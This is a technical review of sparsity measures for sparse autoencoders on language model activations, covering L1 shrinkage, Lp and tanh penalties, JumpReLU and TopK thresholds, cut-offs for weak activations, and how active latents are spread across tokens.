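In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) addressed shrinkage during training. A Gated SAE splits the encoder into two parts that share most of their weights. One part decides which latents are active and the other estimates how strongly, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. An extra loss term penalizes poor reconstruction from the first part's outputs alone, which keeps them from collapsing to zero.

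"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" measures shrinkage with a ratio, γ, which is 1 for reconstructions of the right size and less than 1 for shrunken ones. On a one-layer language model, Gated SAEs had a γ of about 1, while L1 SAEs had a γ below 1 that fell further as λ increased. At many of the sites tested in larger models, Gated SAEs needed about half the L0 of L1 SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions equally well. In these comparisons, the L1 SAEs had dictionaries 50% wider so that both types would take the same amount of compute to train.

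To test how much of the Gated SAE's gain came from removing shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained L1 SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. The L1 penalty had also led the SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling can't repair.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found a larger role for the activations themselves when it repeated an experiment devised by Gao and colleagues. The experiment fixes the active latents on each input and re-fits only their activations to minimise the error. For an L1 SAE, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the activations by nearly a quarter on average. For a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, the average activation did not change. These findings are compatible with the earlier result,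 because re-fitting every activation separately allows much more freedom than one scale and offset per latent. An L1 dictionary is still likely to understate activations, which matters when ranking latents by activation or comparing strengths across inputs.

### L1 as an axis for comparison

L1 works as a penalty, but it makes a poor horizontal axis for a sparsity–reconstruction plot because it fails the scaling axiom. Dividing every activation in code A by 10 and multiplying the decoder directions by 10 lowers L1 from 16 to 1.6 without changing the reconstruction. Training would lower the penalty this way if nothing prevented it. There are two usual remedies. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every decoder direction at 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in their paper on JumpReLU, describe the other remedy, which is to multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction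 before summing.

Neither remedy makes L1 comparable between models or layers, because larger activation vectors need larger codes. Wright and Sharkey's retraining undoes shrinkage, which raises the activations, so a better reconstruction from the same latents can look less sparse by L1. L1 also gives codes A, B and C the same value.

L1 has the practical advantage of not requiring a cut-off for which values count as active. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) plots error against both L0 and L1. One of the methods it compares finds codes by gradual optimisation and leaves many tiny non-zero values, so its L0 had to be plotted at several cut-offs.

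### Penalties that flatten out

A penalty closer to a count should rise quickly when a latent switches on and then level off. One family raises each activation to a power p between 0 and 1. The Lp quasi-norm is

‖z‖ₚ = (Σ zᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

For 0 < p < 1, Lp is only a quasi-norm because the Lp value of a sum can exceed the sum of the Lp values. At p = ½, the vectors [1, 0] and [0, 1] each have a value of 1, but their sum, [1, 1], has a value of 4.

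At p = ½ the three codes score 64 for A, 43.6 for B and 50.2 for C, where lower means sparser. This is the order that Gini and Hoyer give, and L0 disagrees with it. Training losses usually leave out the outer power and penalise Σ zᵢᵖ, which approaches L0 as p falls:

| Code | p = 1 (L1) | p = ½ | p = 0.2 | p → 0 (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 8.00 | 5.28 | 4 |
| B: 13, 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 6.61 | 4.67 | 4 |
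| C: 10, 5.5, and five at 0.1 | 16 | 7.09 | 6.15 | 7 |

Code C is sparser than A at p = ½ and less sparse at p = 0.2. The order switches at about p = 0.32, below which C's five weak latents outweigh the concentration of its two strong ones. The ranking of these codes therefore depends on p, so a paper that uses an Lp measure has to state p.

Other penalties level off in different ways. The slope of each one determines how hard training pushes an activation down:

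| Penalty on an activation a | Slope at 0.01 | Slope at 1 | Slope at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (L1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| √a (p = ½) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| log(1 + a) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| tanh(a) | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| log(1 + a²) | 0.02 | 1 | 0.20 |

The first four penalties have a substantial slope near zero, so they can set a weak latent to exactly zero. The last one, long popular in sparse coding, has almost no slope there. In the one-latent problem it shrinks weak activations but never makes them exactly zero, and a dictionary trained with it could have a high L0 despite a low penalty.

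The same trade-off occurs in regression. *A Short Note of Comparison between Convex and Non-convex Penalized Likelihood* (2025) compares the lasso with the SCAD and MCP penalties, whose slopes are positive for small coefficients and zero for large ones. In a simulation with 200 observations and 1,000 candidate variables, of which 10 mattered, SCAD and MCP could select the right number of variables without the lasso's bias on large coefficients.

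The one-latent problem shows what these shapes do to an SAE. Suppose four latents have decoder directions at right angles, so that each can be solved separately, and they have to reconstruct the inputs 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 4. With λ = 1, the best activations are:

| Input | L1 | √a | tanh(a) | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.20 |
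| 4 | 3.50 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| **Active latents** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Sum of activations** | 4.60 | 4.82 | 5.50 | 5.20 |
| **Squared error** | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

Tanh keeps the same three latents as L1 with well under half the error, because it hardly shrinks the strong ones. It would be a clear improvement on a plot of L0 against error.

Non-convex penalties are harder to optimise. The slope of √a becomes infinite as a approaches zero, so when a latent is barely active, the gradient of the penalty outweighs that of the reconstruction error and pushes the activation back to zero. Gradient descent can therefore leave a latent stuck at zero even when the input is 4 and the best activation is 3.87.

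### Square roots, annealing and tanh

In 2024, Riggs and Brinkmann replaced each activation in the L1 penalty with its square root, which is the p = ½ case. Their forum post, *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, reports lower reconstruction error with fewer active latents on Pythia-70M. They also removed the weakest activations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the square root alone.

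Karvonen and colleagues dealt with the optimisation problem by lowering p during training, a method they call p-annealing. They keep p at 1, where the penalty is easiest to optimise, for the first 10,000 steps, then lower it steadily to 0.2. Lowering p changes the size of the penalty, so they keep adjusting λ to hold its overall strength roughly constant. Their early runs that started at a low p tended to get stuck in poor solutions.

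They tested the method on two small language models, one trained on chess games and one on Othello games. The state of the board provides a list of things a good dictionary should represent, such as a knight on f3. Their coverage score finds the latent that best predicts each item on the list and averages how well these latents do. SAEs trained with p-annealing beat ordinary L1 SAEs on coverage and on the usual plots, and roughly matched the coverage of Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation per training step. In some comparisons, Gated SAEs preserved the model's predictions better. Both methods reduced shrinkage, which was mild in the chess model (γ around 0.98) and larger in the Othello model (around 0.80).

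P-annealing can leave many latents unused. *Aligned Training* (2026) applied it to Pythia 160M with 4,096 latents, and only about 73% of them ever fired. Adding a technique that keeps encoder and decoder directions aligned brought nearly all the latents into use and increased the variance explained at most sparsity levels.

One of these trials, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), used the penalty (A/B) tanh(Ba), which has slope A near zero, like an L1 penalty with coefficient A, and levels off at A/B. SAEs trained with it had a better trade-off between L0 and the language model's loss than L1 SAEs, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret.

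Anthropic traced the difference to latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. Changing A and B over a wide range didn't remove them. One explanation is that L1 helps by continuing to push down strong activations, which tanh does not do. Anthropic rejected the simplest version of this idea, that only the total downward pressure on a latent matters, because a strong enough tanh penalty should then have eliminated the frequent latents.

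This is a failure of L0 as well as tanh, because the plot showed an improvement while interpretability, which L0 is supposed to stand in for, got worse. Anthropic described the work as preliminary and gave no interpretability scores, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

The penalty returned a year later in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which recommends tanh(4a) in a JumpReLU SAE, with each activation multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. This is close to a count of active latents, since an activation of 0.5 adds 0.96 to the sum and an activation of 5 adds 1. The recipe also includes a small penalty to revive latents that have stopped firing. Anthropic offered the recipe as a starting point and had not tested each choice separately.

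### Training on L0 itself

JumpReLU SAEs don't need a proxy for L0 because training can estimate how mean L0 changes with each latent's threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues do this with a straight-through estimator, which keeps the step at the threshold in the forward pass but uses an artificial slope in the backward pass. This slope is −1/ε for pre-activations within a window of width ε around the threshold and zero outside it.

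Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that averaging the artificial slopes over many tokens estimates how densely a latent's pre-activations fall around its threshold. The substitute works because this density determines how much mean L0 changes when the threshold moves slightly. Suppose that in a million tokens, 50 of a latent's pre-activations fall in a window of width 0.001 around its threshold. At that density, raising the threshold by 0.01 would switch the latent off on about 500 tokens and lower mean L0 by 0.0005. If the window is too narrow, it leaves too few tokens to average, and if it is too wide, it counts tokens that a small move would not affect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on a width of 0.001 for activations scaled to a standard size.

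A similar estimate tells the SAE how much the reconstruction would suffer. For each latent the gradient of the average loss is

(average reconstruction cost at the threshold − λ) × density at the threshold

so the threshold rises while a borderline activation saves less error than the λ it costs, and stops when the two are equal. In the one-latent problem this happens at √λ, the cut-off that minimises the L0 loss exactly.

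In this scheme, the sparsity penalty updates only the thresholds, and all the other weights are trained only to reconstruct the input. Each threshold sets weak activations to zero, and nothing shrinks the ones that exceed it. Anthropic's 2025 recipe instead applies the artificial gradients to every parameter.

JumpReLU SAEs also had dense latents, and more of them than Gated SAEs did, although they never exceeded 0.06% of the dictionary. Later training methods add a penalty on high firing frequency. Human raters found randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs about equally interpretable. So training on the number of active latents, or on something close to it, repeatedly produces some latents that fire very often, but it doesn't always make the typical latent harder to interpret.

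### Adaptive lasso and elastic-net SAEs

Some recent work modifies the L1 penalty instead of replacing it. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) uses two methods from regression. The adaptive lasso gives each variable its own penalty, small for variables that already appear important and large for the rest. The elastic net adds a penalty on squared activations, which stabilises the solution when several decoder directions are nearly parallel.

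The SAE keeps a running average of each latent's activation and compares it with a reference, the average among the most active 5% of latents. A latent whose running average is a quarter of the reference gets twice the normal L1 penalty, and one whose average is four times the reference gets half. The squared penalty is the same for all latents.

The combination matters, because neither idea worked alone on Pythia 70M. The adaptive lasso often collapsed, and the elastic net gave codes that were not sparse. Plain L1 lost up to about 25% of its activation strength at an L0 of about 22. Their main comparison is with TopK SAEs:

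| Model and approximate L0 | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive elastic net | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 16 | 0.680 | 0.632 | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia 70M, 32 | 0.760 | 0.719 | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Pythia 70M, 128 | 0.904 | 0.854 | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 0.505 | 0.199 | 88.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 0.656 | 0.469 | 80.3% | 39.3% |

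The adaptive elastic net uses more of its dictionary in every comparison except the first, but it always reconstructs less well, and much less well on Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's larger model. The TopK baseline was also at a disadvantage because Chaudhry and colleagues trained every model without the auxiliary loss that normally revives dead latents in TopK SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used that loss and found few dead latents in TopK SAEs of the same width on Gemma 2 9B.

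The method doesn't eliminate shrinkage either, although that was one of its aims. At an L0 of 128 on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.876 on a scale where 1 means no shrinkage, compared with 0.954 for TopK. The squared penalty is a plausible cause, since it penalizes strong activations most heavily. It may also explain why activity is spread more evenly over the dictionary. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this spread to heavier penalties on highly active latents, but their formula gives those latents lighter L1 penalties. They leave human judgements of interpretability to future work, so it is not yet known whether the extra working latents are useful to a human reader.

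### Each measure favours the dictionaries trained on it

In the four-input example, the L1 and L0 solutions have nearly the same squared error (0.91 and 0.97), but which one is sparser depends on the measure. The L1 solution has a lower L1 norm, 4.6 compared with 5.2, but it has three active latents while the L0 solution has two.

The usual sparsity–reconstruction plots with L0 on the horizontal axis favor JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which are designed to do well on L0, over L1 SAEs, which are designed to do well on L1. Part of the improvement is real, because removing shrinkage makes the activations more accurate. But the plot can't distinguish a better dictionary from one that is only better suited to L0. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* observes that the newer SAEs improve the trade-off between sparsity and loss, but that none is definitively better on downstream tasks.

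Evidence from outside the training loss is therefore stronger. In the Gated SAE study, raters who mostly did not know which SAE a latent came from scored its interpretability from 0 to 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, not a statistically significant difference, even though these SAEs needed about half the L0 at many sites. Karvonen and colleagues' coverage score is also independent of the loss, because no SAE is trained on the positions of chess pieces. P-annealing's gain on this score is better evidence for the method than its gain at equal L0.

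## Near-zero activations and the cut-off for counting a latent as active

L0 counts weak activations the same as strong ones. In a 2024 progress update from Google DeepMind, Conmy and Nanda's team reported that SAEs often have many small non-zero activations that inflate L0 but matter little for the reconstruction or the language model's loss. Researchers can exclude these by counting only activations above a cut-off, but the count then depends on the cut-off they choose.

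### Where tiny activations come from

Features in superposition interfere with each other, so a ReLU latent can activate even when its own feature is absent. The encoder bias usually prevents this by keeping the pre-activation negative, but rare failures add up across a wide dictionary. If each of 16,000 latents fires by mistake on one token in a thousand, mean L0 rises by 16.

Smooth activation functions rarely give exact zeros. Softplus, log(1 + eᵃ), is a smoothed ReLU that is positive for every input, so an SAE that used it would have an L0 equal to its dictionary width on every token. At a pre-activation of −5, for example, softplus gives 0.0067. GELU, a common activation function inside language models, gives small negative values for negative inputs, such as −0.16 at −1. With GELU, L0 therefore also depends on whether it counts only positive values or all nonzero values.

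TopK keeps weak activations when a token has fewer than k strong ones. In the earlier two-token example with k = 2, it kept activations of 0.3 and 0.2 on the second token only because there were no stronger ones. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and would prefer to fix the average number of active latents.

On tokens with many positive pre-activations, however, TopK removes the weakest ones. Gao and colleagues tested the overall effect on GPT-2 Small with a program that searches for short token patterns to predict when a latent fires. At similar L0, the patterns correctly predicted more than 1.5 times as large a share of the activations in TopK SAEs as in ReLU SAEs, with only slightly more false alarms. This suggests that TopK leaves fewer stray activations than ReLU, despite the quota.

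Numerical precision can also change the count. A computer rounds each step of the sum that produces a pre-activation, so a value just below zero can come out just above it. The storage format matters too, even between 16-bit formats. Float16 rounds positive numbers below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero, but bfloat16 can store much smaller ones. Few pre-activations in a ReLU SAE should fall that close to zero. With softplus the difference could be large, because pre-activations below about −17.3 would count as active in bfloat16 but inactive in float16.

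### Thresholded L0

Thresholded L0 is the number of latents whose activation exceeds a stated cut-off τ:

L0(τ) = number of latents with zᵢ > τ

Ordinary L0 is the case τ = 0. The three example codes change places repeatedly as τ rises:

| Code | τ = 0 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 2 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B: 13, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C: 10, 5.5, and five at 0.1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

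At a cut-off of 0.05, C has seven active latents and is the least sparse code. At 0.2 it has two and is the sparsest. B is the sparsest at 2, and A is the sparsest at 5, where it has no active latents. A cut-off of 5 is plainly too high for A, but a single cut-off for thousands of latents with different typical strengths can also be too high for some of them.

If you plot L0(τ) against τ, the curve starts at L0 and falls in steps, and the area under it is the L1 norm. An activation of 4 adds one to the count at every cut-off from 0 up to 4, so it adds 4 to the area. All three codes have an area of 16. L0 gives only the curve's height at τ = 0 and L1 gives only the area under it, so neither shows at which cut-offs the curve falls.

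### Absolute and relative cut-offs

The simplest cut-off is one absolute value for every latent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses 10⁻⁶ when it selects latents for interpretability scoring, and drops a latent if none of its activations outside its strongest examples exceeds that value. A cut-off this low removes little besides numerical residue. A cut-off high enough to remove ordinary weak activations depends on the scale of the code, which is arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, therefore advises researchers to record decoder lengths and input normalisation when they compare dictionaries.

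*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) removes the effect of decoder length by multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder direction and treating the product as the activation. Input scaling still varies between papers. Gao and colleagues scale every input vector to length 1, while Templeton and colleagues scale their inputs so that the average squared length equals the number of entries. For GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 entries, a typical vector is about 28 times as long under the second convention, so a cut-off of 0.1 under the first corresponds to about 2.8 under the second.

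The scale of the activations can also change while the cut-off stays fixed. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which studies models trained repeatedly on their own output, works out a simple case. If a coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, its absolute value exceeds τ with probability 2Φ(−τ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With τ = 1, raising s from 0.5 to 1 raises this probability from 4.6% to 32%, so the count grows sevenfold even though the directions have not changed. The paper offers this only as an illustration, since growth in variance alone cannot explain why retraining the SAE narrowed the gap in L0 in its experiments.

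A relative cut-off avoids the problem of scale by counting a latent only if its activation exceeds, say, 10% of its maximum activation. But this makes the count for one token depend on the latents' activations on other tokens. If the five weak latents in code C each have a maximum of 0.5, their cut-off is 0.05 and all of them count, whereas if they reach 13 on other tokens, their cut-off is 1.3 and none of them count.

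A latent's highest activation also grows with the amount of text. If a latent's non-zero activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected maximum is about 7.5 over a thousand activations and 14.4 over a million, so a cut-off set as a percentage of the maximum would nearly double. The researcher still has to choose the percentage.

*Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* compares four ways of choosing which weak activations to set to zero in an SAE trained on Pythia-70M: an absolute cut-off, a percentage of each latent's maximum, a quantile of each latent's activations, and a fixed number of the weakest latents on each token. The absolute cut-off gave the best trade-off between L0 and the language model's loss, even though it is the same for every latent.

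The last two methods can prune a code but can't help measure its sparsity, because the drop in L0 doesn't show how many weak activations the dictionary had. Removing the weakest 10% of every latent's activations lowers mean L0 by 10% in any dictionary, and removing the three weakest active latents from every token lowers it by three, provided that each token has at least three.

### JumpReLU's argument about false positives

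JumpReLU gives each latent its own cut-off and learns it during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues justify this with a small model of one latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present, and low but not always negative when the feature is absent. The argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Here are five tokens, two of which contain the feature:

| Feature present? | Pre-activation | ReLU | ReLU, offset lowered by 0.5 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 |
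|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Yes | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

1. Plain ReLU gets the strength right on the last two tokens but also fires on the second and third. These are false positives, and they raise L0.
2. Lowering the encoder's offset by 0.5 removes the false positives. It also subtracts 0.5 from the two correct activations, so the latent now understates its feature, much as it would under an L1 penalty.
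3. JumpReLU compares the pre-activation with a threshold but does not subtract the threshold from it. The false positives disappear and the correct activations keep their full size. Gated SAEs rely on the same idea.

With ReLU, lengthening the decoder direction only partly makes up for the lost 0.5, because the loss is the same for every activation, while a longer decoder direction multiplies them all. The best multiplier here is about 1.13, which turns 1.5 and 4.5 into 1.7 and 5.1. The weaker activation is still below its correct value of 2, and the stronger one is now above its correct value of 5.

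The argument assumes that a gap separates the pre-activations with the feature from those without it. If the feature were also present on a token with a pre-activation of 0.3, no threshold could avoid both kinds of error. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude that token, while a threshold of 0.25 would include it but also include the pre-activation of 0.4, where the feature is absent.

Training also uses no labels for which tokens contain the feature. The penalty λ determines where the threshold settles, so λ is the arbitrary choice, and two JumpReLU SAEs with different values of λ have different cut-offs for counting a latent as active. The L0 of a JumpReLU SAE is therefore already a thresholded count, whereas the L0 of a ReLU SAE on the same plot has a cut-off of zero.

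### Counting latents by what they contribute

A more direct approach is to count a latent only if removing it makes a stated difference. For the reconstruction, the difference is easy to calculate. Removing latent i raises the squared error by

Δᵢ = zᵢ²‖wᵢ‖² + 2zᵢ wᵢ·(x − x̂)

where wᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and x − x̂ is the error that remains with the latent in place. If that error is at right angles to wᵢ, the second term is zero. If the decoder directions also have length 1, Δᵢ is just the squared activation. In code C the two strong latents then contribute 100 and 30.25, and each of the weak ones contributes 0.01. A researcher who requires a contribution above 0.5 would count two latents, exactly as an absolute cut-off of √0.5, or 0.71, would.

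The functional test differs from an absolute cut-off when the second term is not zero. Suppose a latent has an activation of 0.1 and a decoder direction of length 1, and the remaining error has a component of −0.1 along that direction. Then Δᵢ = 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so removing the latent improves the reconstruction. The test therefore excludes the latent for any required contribution above zero.

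Testing latents one at a time can miss their combined effect. If the five weak latents in code C have directions at right angles, removing all five adds 0.05 to the squared error, the sum of their separate contributions. If they all point the same way, removing all five adds 0.25. Redundancy causes a similar problem when the test uses the language model's loss. If either of two latents is enough to support a prediction, removing only one changes nothing, so the test may count neither as active.

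A test on the loss also takes much more computation, since the model has to run again for every active latent at each token. With a mean L0 of 65, testing the two million tokens that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used to measure L0 would take about 136 million extra runs. Gao and colleagues removed the latents of GPT-2 Small one by one and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed over 16 positions, to measure how widely each latent's effects spread across the vocabulary. Researchers could use the same procedure on a small sample to decide which latents count as active, but they would still have to choose the required effect, the text, and whether "removing" a latent means setting it to zero or to its average.

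### Whether weak activations mean anything

Weak activations can carry some signal, so a researcher can't set the cut-off simply by finding the level at which noise ends. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes its activations easy to check. When the latent was barely active, 25% of the tokens were Arabic, compared with 98% above an activation of 5. But only 0.13% of all tokens were Arabic, so Arabic tokens were still about 190 times more common among the weakest activations than in the text as a whole.

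Templeton and colleagues found a more gradual change in Claude 3 Sonnet. The strongest activations of one latent were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones also included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They suggest that activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. In either case, a cut-off would discard that information. An imperfect dictionary could also produce this pattern.

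*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, estimates by eye that the Golden Gate Bridge latent's label fits fewer than 10% of its activations, and adds that a higher threshold would exclude some of the true cases. A commenter on the post argues for weighting each activation by its strength instead of counting all activations equally. Bricken and colleagues had plotted the Arabic latent this way, and most of its total activation came from Arabic text.

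These examples concern a few latents with unusually clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested latents more broadly, using TopK SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. They asked a judge to pick the odd one out from five passages, four that activated a latent to a similar degree and one that didn't activate it. Chance accuracy was 20%. Human judges were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. Accuracy was lower for the weakest tenth of activations but still well above chance, and it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable latents. However, TopK had already removed activations outside the top 32 on each token, so the weakest tenth here may be cleaner than the weakest tenth in a ReLU SAE.

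In a second test, all five passages activated the latent, but one activated it more strongly or more weakly than the others. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth, a language model picked out the weak one 51% of the time. Strong and weak activations of the same latent therefore often occur in recognisably different contexts, even when both are interpretable.

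Weak activations have a poor reputation partly because of how researchers write explanations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that explanations written from a latent's strongest examples predicted its weaker activations badly. Explanations written from examples of all strengths also did worse on weak activations, but the drop was smaller. However, these broader explanations were sometimes too general to be useful.

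The least favourable evidence comes from Conmy and Nanda's team, who kept an SAE's decoder but replaced its encoder with a search procedure. This procedure repeatedly picks the latent that best matches what is still missing from the reconstruction, then adjusts the activations of all the latents it has picked. At a similar L0 of about 40, the encoder and the search procedure agreed closely on when one interpretable latent was strongly active, but the weak activations they gave that latent were barely correlated. The team didn't know whether the weak activations were noise or real signals that the two methods detect differently.

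### What happens when the weak activations go

Removing weak activations tests whether they are useful without requiring anyone to interpret them. On Pythia-70M, Riggs and Brinkmann halved L0 with an absolute cut-off, which raised the language model's loss by about 0.08. The probability the model assigned to the correct next token therefore fell by about 8% on geometric average. They had reasoned that if weak activations only modelled noise, removing them would raise the reconstruction error but not the loss. Both rose, so the weaker half of the activations was useful, though only slightly given how many activations it contained.

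Gao and colleagues added latents to the reconstruction in order of strength, starting with the strongest. In ReLU SAEs, the error kept falling until every positive latent was in use. In TopK SAEs, it fell until the number of latents slightly exceeded the k used in training, then rose substantially. A weak activation can therefore improve the reconstruction in one SAE and worsen it in another, depending on which activations the decoder was trained on.

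### Reporting a curve over cut-offs

Some public code applies no cut-off. The AI Safety Foundation's *L0 norm sparsity metric*, part of an open-source SAE library, uses a PyTorch function to count every entry not exactly equal to zero, then divides by the number of activation vectors. An activation of 10⁻²⁰ therefore counts as an active latent, as would a negative value from GELU. This implements L0 faithfully, but a paper that uses it should mention the lack of a cut-off, since a program that applies a small tolerance could give a different number for the same SAE.

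The evidence does not identify a natural cut-off for counting a latent as active. Weak activations are less reliable than strong ones, but they carry some information, and how much depends on the SAE. Reporting L0 at a single nonzero threshold would therefore replace one arbitrary cut-off, zero, with another. Reporting mean L0 at a range of cut-offs, including zero, is better supported and takes almost no extra computation once the activations are available. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* plots mean L0 across cut-offs for one method. Measures that discount weak activations smoothly avoid a cut-off but depend on a choice of weighting.

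To make such curves comparable, researchers should multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector and divide by the typical length of the input vectors. They should also recompute the reconstruction error and the loss at each cut-off, using only the activations that remain. Otherwise code C would be counted as having two active latents at a cut-off of 0.2, even though its reconstruction still used seven.

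Plotted against the cut-off, a JumpReLU SAE's count of active latents stays flat until the cut-off reaches the SAE's lowest active threshold, whereas the count for a ReLU SAE with many weak activations drops steeply near zero. The choice of cut-off affects which of two SAEs has the lower count only if their curves cross, in which case a claim that one is sparser has to include the cut-off.

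## Mean L0 and the spread of active latents across tokens

Even with an agreed cut-off, dictionaries with the same mean L0 can spread their active latents across tokens very differently. Suppose one dictionary uses 50 latents on every token, while another uses 20 on 80% of tokens and 170 on the rest. The second also has a mean L0 of 50, since 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 170 = 50.

| Active latents per token | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
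|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 50 |
| Median | 50 | 20 |
| 90th percentile | 50 | 170 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 60 |
| Share of all activations on the busiest fifth of tokens | 20% | 68% |

A person who opens the second dictionary at a random token will usually have 20 latents to look up, but one time in five there will be 170. On a sparsity–reconstruction plot, the two dictionaries have the same horizontal position. (Latents also differ in how often they fire, but that is a separate kind of spread.)

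### What each activation function fixes

TopK allows almost no spread in the number of active latents per token. The number drops below k only when a token has fewer than k positive pre-activations. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) reports that this happened often at k = 640, but not at values from 20 to 320.

BatchTopK fixes only the total number of active latents in each training batch. With k = 50 and the batches of 4,096 tokens that Bussmann and colleagues used, it would keep the 204,800 largest activations regardless of which tokens they fell on, so it could produce either of the dictionaries above. After training, they replace this pooling with a single threshold, calculated by averaging the smallest surviving activation from each of several batches, so the mean L0 is no longer fixed at k. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs with k = 140 on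 image embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and measured a mean L0 of 152.8. On Gemma 2 2B, a k of 320 gave a mean of 302.3.

JumpReLU allows any number of active latents per token and does not fix the total per batch. During training, the penalty influences the mean number per token.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes the total number of active latents for each token across a whole model. It applies to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. With L layers, it keeps the L × k highest-scoring latents on each token, regardless of layer, so L0 at a single layer can vary from token to token.

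### Why uneven allocation can lower the error

The first few latents on a token usually reduce the error more than later ones, and on some tokens additional latents stop helping much sooner than on others. In the following example, two tokens each have four available latents. The decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so leaving out a latent adds its squared activation to the error.

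| Token | Available activations | Error with two latents per token | Error with the four largest activations overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 (one latent) |
| Hard | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 13 | 4 (three latents) |
| **Total** | | 13.5 | 5.5 |

Mean L0 is 2 in both cases. The easy token's second latent reduces the error by only 1, while the hard token's third reduces it by 9, so moving one latent from the easy token to the hard one lowers the total error by 8. No further move lowers it. *Priors in Time* (2025) expresses the difference with Lagrange multipliers, which act as penalties for activating one more latent. TopK has a separate penalty for every token, whereas BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. The λ in a JumpReLU SAE is also a single penalty for all tokens.

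Varying the number of active latents across tokens helps only if the extra latents go to tokens where they reduce error more. If every token followed the error curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, using 32 latents on half the tokens and 128 on the other half would give an average error of 0.38 at a mean L0 of 80. Using 64 on every token would give an error of 0.37 at a mean L0 of 64.

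BatchTopK assumes that larger activations contribute more to the reconstruction. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) calls this assumption the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. It holds exactly in the example above, but Ayonrinde points out that a weak activation may still be critical in some contexts, and that latents may have different natural scales. JumpReLU avoids the scale problem by giving each latent its own threshold.

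The length of the input vector also affects how many latents are active under JumpReLU. On the first token of the earlier two-token example, two of the three positive pre-activations exceeded the threshold of 0.5. If the encoder has no offset, doubling the input doubles them to 6.0, 2.4 and 0.8, so all three exceed the threshold. Under TopK the count would stay the same. Using more latents on long vectors reduces the total squared error, because errors on long vectors are larger, but a longer vector doesn't necessarily contain more concepts.

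### How the count varies in practice

Bussmann and colleagues plotted the number of active latents per token for a BatchTopK SAE. The number ranged from 1 to more than 80, with a separate peak at the low end from the beginning-of-sequence token. Ayonrinde found a similar distribution on GPT-2 Small, with one main peak and a smaller one at about 10 latents for the same token. Ayonrinde had scaled every input to the same norm, so differences in norm can't explain the smaller peak.

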